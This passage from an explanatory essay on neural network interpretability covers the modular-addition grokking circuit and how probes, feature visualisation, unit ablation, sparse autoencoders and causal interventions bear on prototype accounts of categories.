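In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs (about 3,830) and tested it on all the others. It eventually got nearly all of the test pairs right.

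We can treat this as a classification task in which the 113 answers are the categories, but averaging the members of each category gives 113 identical prototypes, which can't distinguish one answer from another. The pairs with the answer 37 are (0, 37), (1, 36) and so on, up to (112, 38). Each number from 0 to 112 appears once in first place and once in second place, so the average pair is (56, 56). The same is true of every other answer.

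The transformer's input doesn't represent the size of a number, because each number has its own code with a single 1 in it. If the first and second numbers have separate sets of units, a held-out pair shares no active unit with any training pair that has the same answer, because two different pairs with the same answer must differ in both numbers. It does share one with about 67 training pairs, all with other answers. A rule that averaged the training inputs for each answer and chose the nearest average would therefore get every held-out pair wrong.

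Overlap can help only if a network ignores the order of the two numbers. It can then answer (100, 50) because it has trained on (50, 100). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, observed a stage like this in a simpler network that they trained on 75% of the pairs. The network first answered all the training pairs and their mirror images correctly but got all the remaining pairs wrong, and it learned to answer those only later.

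### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues' transformer also fitted its training pairs long before its accuracy on held-out pairs rose to nearly 100%, which took about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. It didn't happen without weight decay or some other penalty that discourages memorising.

By examining the weights and activities, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, so that the number a is at the angle

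w · a, where w = 2πk/113

Increasing a by 113 adds k full turns and leads back to the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how far round each step of 1 goes. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, the input weights supply the sine and cosine of the two angles. The attention and hidden layers then combine them using the standard identities

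cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, the readout scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies w. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, which happens when c is the right answer.

An example is 100 + 50 at frequency 14. Dividing 14 × 100 = 1,400 by 113 leaves a remainder of 44, so 100 is 44/113 of the way round the circle, at 140.2°. Similarly, 50 is at 22/113, or 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The identities then give a cosine of −0.86 and a sine of −0.50 for the sum, which puts it 66/113 of the way round, at 210.3°. This is also the position of 37, because 14 × 37 = 518 leaves a remainder of 66.

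One frequency isn't enough to identify the answer. The table shows the scores of three possible answers if all five frequencies have equal weight, which is roughly true of the real network.

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 36 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |

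At frequency 14, the answer 45 is almost indistinguishable from the correct answer, 37, but the other frequencies separate them. The answer 36 scores far lower than 45, even though it is wrong by only 1.

A description might fit the activities without being how the network gets its answers, so Nanda and colleagues tested it with causal interventions. They replaced the activities of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values calculated from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. The strictest test was on the hidden layer. According to the theory, the readout uses only ten directions in it, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss,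 while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

The held-out pairs were new combinations of familiar parts, which limits the test's bearing on the argument with Marcus. Every number appeared in the training set in both positions, and every answer occurred about 34 times. If the researchers had left out every pair with the answer 37, training would only have pushed the score for 37 down, as it did with the last digit of Marcus's binary numbers.

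### What later work changed

Later studies confirm the sines and cosines but revise the step that combines them. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed hundreds of networks trained on addition modulo 59, including transformers of the same kind. They found that most of them begin by adding the two points on the circle, rather than the two angles. The sum of the points is

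2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction depends on a + b, as it should, but its length also depends on a − b. In the example above, the length is 1.64. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the length is close to zero and that frequency contributes very little, so the network has to rely on the other frequencies. This finding is compatible with that of Nanda and colleagues, because it concerns the hidden units' sums before the nonlinear function, and they found the sine and cosine of the full angle after it.

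He and colleagues worked out how this dependence on a − b affects the final scores. In their network, each hidden unit responds to one frequency and gives a noisy score to every answer, and most of the noise cancels when the scores are added. The remaining noise produces two false peaks, at twice the first number and twice the second. For 3 + 9 modulo 23, their formula gives 10.5 to the right answer, 12, 4.75 to each of 6 and 18, and −1 to every other answer, all multiplied by a common factor. The formula assumes that hidden units square their sums and that all frequencies are equally represented. No single unit represents an answer, so the third of the four claims about prototypes is false here.

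McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to networks with up to four layers. They describe each hidden unit as narrowing down the answer to a set of spaced-out numbers. With a modulus of 66, for example, a unit with frequency 11 responds the same way to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Together, several units with different frequencies leave only one answer. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer from the others by a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

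It is less clear why training finds this solution. He and colleagues showed that when the starting weights are small, all frequencies begin to grow within each hidden unit, and the one with the best combination of starting size and alignment between input and output weights becomes dominant. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier analyses assume sines and cosines are the right description, and tries instead to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

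### Prototypes at the last step

The end of the calculation still gives the prototype account some support. By then, all pairs with the answer 37, for example, have nearly the same sines and cosines, so they cluster round a common average. The readout compares a pair's position with one point for each possible answer. In the idealised version, these 113 points are all equally far from the origin, so the answer with the largest inner product is also the nearest one. The second and fourth claims, that categories cluster round a centre and that the network uses closeness to it, are therefore roughly true of this network.

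But these centres don't explain how the network answers sums it has never seen. The trigonometric calculation does the hard part, which is getting (100, 50) to the same place as (0, 37), a pair that shares no number with it. A nearest-mean rule could read off the answer only because earlier layers had already computed it.

Closeness to a centre can explain a correct response when the new input shares features with members of its category, as most held-out photographs do and as "boy" did with "girl" and "Bob". It can't explain why confidence rises far from the training data, which happens because scores keep growing as the input moves further in one direction. To copy a digit that was always 0 in training, a network needs a code or a learning rule that applies what it learns about one digit to another. To add two numbers it hasn't seen together, it needs a calculation that works for every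 pair.

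## What interpretability methods can and cannot show

Nanda and colleagues could test their account of the addition network because they had worked out its entire calculation and knew which ten directions mattered. Nobody has a comparable account of a network that classifies photographs or writes text. Researchers study such networks with more general methods. Each method provides evidence about only some of the four claims and can give a positive result even when the network isn't using a prototype.

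### Clusters and maps of similarity

The simplest method is to average the hidden activities of each category and check whether items lie closest to their own category's average. Any set of labelled items has averages, even if the labels mean nothing, so the existence of an average does not show that the members of a category cluster round a centre, which is the second claim. A high proportion of items lying closest to their own average does seem to support that claim.

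Suppose a layer has 1,000 units whose activities are pure noise with a variance of 1, and we sort the items at random into groups of ten. An item's squared distance is about 900 from its own group's average, which includes the item, and about 1,100 from another group's average. The difference of 200 is about seven times its typical random variation, so nearly every item lies closest to its own group's average. Leave-one-out testing, which excludes the item from that average, raises the 900 to about 1,111 and removes the advantage. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels is another good check.

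Comparing two networks is harder, because they may have different numbers of hidden units, and a unit in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing the distances between hidden activities instead. The researcher lists the distance for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists. If the canary–salmon, canary–oak and salmon–oak distances are 2, 6 and 5 in one network and 20, 58 and 52 in the other, the correlation is above 0.99, because the two hidden layers arrange the inputs in nearly the same way at different scales.

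This makes Churchland's claim about similar partitions measurable. In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) extended the method and applied it to many small networks. Networks that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements, which also matched how people judge colours to be related. Networks that recognised faces did not always develop the same arrangements, which sometimes reflected artificial relations rather than what people would call facial similarity. Two networks can therefore learn the same kind of task and still place its categories differently, as Saxe and colleagues found for networks with large starting weights.

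Two networks' distance maps may agree because both networks inherited the arrangement from their inputs. Comparing each map with the distances between the raw inputs tests for this. A map also doesn't show whether the network uses the distances. Nor does agreement show that a category is organized around a prototype, since the maps could match perfectly even if the category's members formed a ring with nothing in the middle.

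### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activities of a network's hidden layer while the network's weights stay fixed. If a linear probe can tell birds from fish, a flat boundary separates the two categories in that layer. This does not show that each category clusters around a prototype, because two categories can be separable without forming clusters.

A probe may also find information that the network doesn't use. Yang and colleagues trained a network with aeroplanes and dogs merged under a single label, and a new readout could still separate the two. The network had no output for that distinction, so its task didn't require it.

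Another risk is that the probe learns the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their main example of a real task was labelling each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

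| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising words. The control can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity being easier to read there.

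*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same random label every time, so the best possible model just memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.5% of the random labels right, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The random labels are more closely related to the hidden activities than they seem, because those activities usually identify the word, and the word determines its label.

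The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden activities encode the property. That is reasonable, but the network may encode the property without using it.

The right control for a probe depends on what other information could predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the shuffled-label control.

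When probing for categories, the most useful precaution is to test the probe on items it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on "robin" and "sparrow" can't classify "heron" by memorising words, so if it succeeds, it must be relying on something that the hidden activities for all three words share.

### Pictures that maximise a unit's activity

To find out what a hidden unit responds to, researchers often use feature visualisation, which generates a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activity, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that activity. After many steps, the picture may look like a mass of feathers or dog faces. This method seems well suited to testing the third claim, that a single unit stands for the prototype.

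The picture that activates a unit most shows an extreme rather than an average, as with the unit that adds up the eight features of Bowman and colleagues' animals. The picture shows where the unit's activity peaks, but not whether activity falls as images become less like the category's average member.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the picture can be entirely unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. They built a small circuit into a trained network. It contains a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during feature visualisation. The circuit works like this, where ReLU turns negative values into zero and k is a large constant:

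B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that one unit's output depends on whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The unit copies a feather detector when the input is a photograph and a doughnut detector when it is synthetic. Because a feature visualisation is a synthetic image, the unit's visualisation shows a doughnut, even though the unit responds to feathers in every photograph. They also made the visualisations of other units show the Mona Lisa. When they changed the visualisations of the whole last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

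In a second trick, which needed no classifier, the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activity exceeds anything a photograph produces. This works because synthetic images usually excite units far more than photographs do. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy didn't change.

Both tricks require access to the network's weights, and Geirhos and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. More relevant here, they also tested an unaltered network, comparing the activity that each class's visualisation produced in every layer with the activity that photographs produced. In the first two-thirds of the layers, photographs of a class were about as different from that class's visualisation as from photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore strongly activate the "cat" unit while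 producing very different activity from a photograph of a cat in most of the layers.

They also proved a limit that applies to neural networks in general. Suppose we know a unit's highest and lowest activity and the images that produce them. No method can use this information to guarantee a better prediction of the unit's activity for other images than the midpoint of the two values. It can't even guarantee to identify which of the two values a new image's activity is closer to.

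Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them. To confirm that a unit stands for a prototype, a researcher could measure the unit's activity on many held-out photographs and check whether that activity falls as the photographs get farther from the class average, including those beyond the average in the unit's preferred direction.

### Units that respond to one class

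Another way to look for a prototype unit is to measure how much each unit prefers one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used the index

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and b is its average activity for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

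A high score doesn't show that the network needs the unit, so the researchers removed units and measured the damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists three common ways to remove a component's information: replacing its activity with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its activity for a different input. Morcos and colleagues used zero. They had found that fixing units at their average did more harm, so the damage depends partly on the replacement.

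Selective units were not especially important in the networks tested, judging by the damage from removing them. For networks trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

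The same study found that networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on real labels as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the real CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that generalised worst. We would expect the opposite if good generalisation depended on a few prototype units.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by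 only 0.06 points. A unit's selectivity did predict how much removing it lowered accuracy on the class it affected most. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

The two studies are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say, but their result only weakly supports the third claim. The bed unit matters for recognizing several kinds of room, so it detects a feature that those rooms share. If ten units must be removed to lower accuracy by 40 points, no single unit represents the category by itself.

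Removing units from a trained network shows how the network depends on them, but not whether a network has to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In a CIFAR-10 network, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing selective units does more harm early in training than late, and suggests that the selective units in a finished network are left over from that stage.

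### What a sparse autoencoder finds

If no single unit stands for a category, a combination of units might. A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations without using labels. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the hidden activity h of the network under study as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and the z values are the activities of the autoencoder's own hidden units, called latents. There are usually many more latents than units in h, but training allows only a few to be active for any input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each latent and often find a recognisable theme, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Hebrew script.

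A latent that is active only for birds would support a version of the third claim, with a learned direction in place of a unit. But *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the autoencoder's design determines what it can find. In the standard design, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activities in h exceeds a threshold. It is therefore active for everything on one side of a flat boundary, and can isolate a category only if such a boundary separates that category from all the others. The TopK design, which keeps only the k most active latents, instead assumes that categories differ in their angle from the origin and that each takes up the same number of dimensions.

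The researchers built an alternative, SpaDE, that looks for centres. Each latent has a landmark w in activation space, which they call a prototype, and the latents' activities are

z = Sparsemax(−λ · |h − w|²)

Sparsemax turns the list of negative squared distances into shares that add up to 1, and gives distant landmarks a share of exactly zero.

In the earlier example, cats are around 10 on a line and dogs are around 0. A standard autoencoder could describe this with one latent equal to h, which would be 10 for a typical cat, 0 for a typical dog and 30 for the strange picture. SpaDE could instead use landmarks at 0 and 10. With λ = 0.01, an item at 3 gets a share of 0.7 for the dog landmark and 0.3 for the cat landmark, which reproduce it exactly. The strange picture gets a share of 1 for the cat landmark and comes out as 10. Both autoencoders describe ordinary cats and dogs perfectly,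 so we can't tell from their success on those animals whether the network uses a direction or two centres.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on artificial clusters in two dimensions. They gave each latent an F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active for every member of a cluster and for nothing else. The standard design's best latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on one that it couldn't. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both. SpaDE also had the most specialised latents on the hidden activities of DINOv2, an image model, where it scored 1 for a few of the ten classes, including tench and French horn.

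This is evidence that distance separates those classes in DINOv2, as the second claim requires, but not that DINOv2 compares images with the landmarks. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE can split categories too finely and itself assumes that distance separates concepts. A sensible control is to fit several designs to the same activities and treat any structure that appears in only one as a possible product of that design.

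### Directions, centres and corners

Some methods look for extreme points, such as the corners of the polytopes that Park, Choe and colleagues use to describe categories, rather than for directions or centres. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that adding up directions can produce any point in a cone, however far out, while mixing points can produce only points within the bounded shape between them.

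The earlier animal triangle had mammals at (0, 0), birds at (10, 0) and fish at (0, 10). The table shows how three methods would describe the same points.

| What the method looks for | A bird at (10, 0) | The average animal at (3.3, 3.3) | A strange item at (30, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions, one for birds and one for fish | Bird at strength 10 | Bird and fish, each at strength 3.3 | Bird at strength 30 |
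| Three centres, using only the nearest | Bird | Mammal, 4.7 away from the centre | Bird, 20 away from the centre |
| Three corners, mixed in any proportion | All bird | One-third of each | Out of reach; the closest match is all bird |

With only two directions, the method has no latent for mammals, because they lie at the origin. The centres and corners are the same three points, but the average animal is a mammal if the points are read as centres, and an equal mixture of the three if they are read as corners. Directions, centres and corners all fit the typical birds and fish, so the most useful items for deciding which description suits the network are those far from the typical birds and fish, or halfway between them.

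### Unstable sets of latents

A category could also correspond to a set of latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this idea by repeating Shani and colleagues' experiments on language models. They measured the similarity of two words by the number of latents active for both, divided by the number active for either. They then clustered the words and compared the clusters with the human categories, using the same score as before (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The table gives the result for each model's best layer and, where there were several autoencoders, the best autoencoder.

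| Model | Ordinary hidden activities | Sets of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

The sets did slightly better in the three largest Gemma models, but each of those figures comes from the best of six autoencoders, which favours the sets. Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents recover human categories no better than the ordinary activities.

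Within most categories, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the similarity of each item's latents to those of the category's name was close to zero. Because the researchers compared items with the name, the result doesn't show whether typical members lie nearer the category's centre.

In a simpler final experiment, the researchers gave the models sentences such as "This is a shovel." and "This is a yellow shovel.", and looked at the latents active for the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the original latents should stay active and some new ones should become active too. Instead, between 20% and 60% of the original latents usually switched off, and more switched off as the researchers added adjectives. In artificial data built from known directions, wide enough autoencoders kept most of the expected latents, so the failure isn't inevitable.

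This is a bigger problem for defining the prototype of a shovel as a fixed list of latents than for defining it as a point in activation space. The sets record only whether each latent is on or off, so a latent that drops from just above its threshold to just below it counts as lost, even if h has barely moved. In the smallest Gemma model, many of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers, and about 80% of these were close to zero at the noun rather than strongly negative. To separate a real change from a threshold effect, a researcher would also have to measure how far the noun's hidden activity moved relative to the distance between shovels and other tools.

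### A test of the fourth claim

None of these methods tests whether a network classifies a new input by its closeness to a centre. That requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes how close the input is to the centre and records whether the network's answer changes.

A suitable experiment would begin with a trained image classifier and one of its hidden layers. The researcher calculates each class mean m from the training images, then takes a held-out image with hidden activity h and makes the following changes, one at a time, letting the later layers run as usual:

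1. Replace h with the mean of its class.
2. Turn h towards that mean, or away from it, without changing its length.
3. Turn h by the same angle towards the nearest training example of its class.
4. Turn h by the same angle in a random direction.

Turning h through an angle θ gives

h′ = |h| · (cos θ · u + sin θ · t)

where u is h divided by its length, and t is a vector of length 1 at right angles to u that points towards the chosen target. Every turn through the same angle moves h the same distance. Keeping the length fixed matters because a longer vector often produces larger scores whatever its direction. The researcher then measures how far the score for the right class is ahead of its closest rival, since the label alone would miss most small effects.

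Suppose again that category A has members at 0 and 6 on a line and category B has members at 2 and 2.4. A new member of A lies at 0.5. We can't turn a vector on a line, so the table uses moves of half a unit. As before, each category's share is proportional to exp(−squared distance to its mean) under the prototype rule and to its summed similarity under the exemplar rule.

| New position of the item | Share for A, prototype rule (%) | Share for A, exemplar rule (%) |
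|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 3 | 62 |
| 3 (replaced by A's mean) | 65 | 10 |
| 1 (towards A's mean) | 7 | 38 |
| 0 (towards the nearest member of A) | 2 | 82 |

The two rules respond to every change in opposite ways. The contrast would probably be weaker in a real network, but a turn towards the class mean should still help more than an equal turn towards the nearest example if the network uses class means, and less if it relies on stored examples.

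A third possibility is that the network uses a direction and no centre. The prototype column in the table can't rule this out. The difference between the item's squared distances to the two means is 1.6x − 4.16, where x is the item's position, so a plain weighted sum would give the same shares. To help test this possibility, the researcher could turn h past the mean and see whether the lead is largest at the mean's direction. The researcher could also replace h with 2m and 3m. The class score should fall if it depends on closeness to the mean and keep rising if it depends on a direction.

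### Results that would leave the accounts tied

The test is more informative in an earlier layer than in the last hidden layer, because the layers that follow could treat closeness in a more complicated way. Only a linear readout follows the last hidden layer, so anyone can calculate the result of every change there from the readout weights without running the experiment. If neural collapse has aligned those weights with the class means, the direction account and the nearest-mean rule also give the same labels.

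Tight clusters cause a similar problem. If all the training examples of a class lie close to its mean, the nearest example and the mean are in almost the same direction from h, and both turns will help equally. The researcher should therefore choose held-out images for which the two directions differ widely, such as unusual members of varied classes. Even then, an exemplar rule whose similarity falls slowly with distance can behave like a prototype rule.

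Random directions are a weak control. In a layer with 512 units, a random direction typically has only about 4% of its length along any particular line, so a random turn will barely affect the scores under any of the three accounts. Random mixtures of the differences between real training images would be a better comparison, because those directions affect the network's output.

Experiments that alter a network's hidden activity can push it into states that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example with two classes, A and B. Adding the difference between the class means to the hidden activity of a B input changes the network's answer to A, but it does so by activating a later unit that is inactive for every natural A input. Moving the altered activity back into the range of natural A inputs stops the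 answer from changing. An experimenter who saw only the new answer would wrongly conclude that the network had treated the input as an ordinary A.

Replacing h with the class mean cannot activate a ReLU in the next layer that is inactive for every training example of the class. The unit's weighted sum for the mean is the average of its weighted sums for those examples, which are all zero or negative. This guarantee doesn't extend to later layers or to turning h at fixed length. There, the experimenter should check whether any unit becomes active that no natural image of the class activates, and repeat the analysis without the cases where this happens.

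A brief search found no published experiment that makes all of these comparisons, though one may exist. The closest was an intervention on language models in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026). Its prompts contain examples of a task, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small" for opposites. The researchers average the activity of one part of an attention layer over many such prompts, then insert that average into a prompt whose examples have been scrambled, such as "house → cold". They measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. A large increase shows that an average can be enough to steer the model towards a task. But the average is over prompts for a task rather than members of a category, and the measure doesn't depend on how close the original activity was to that average.
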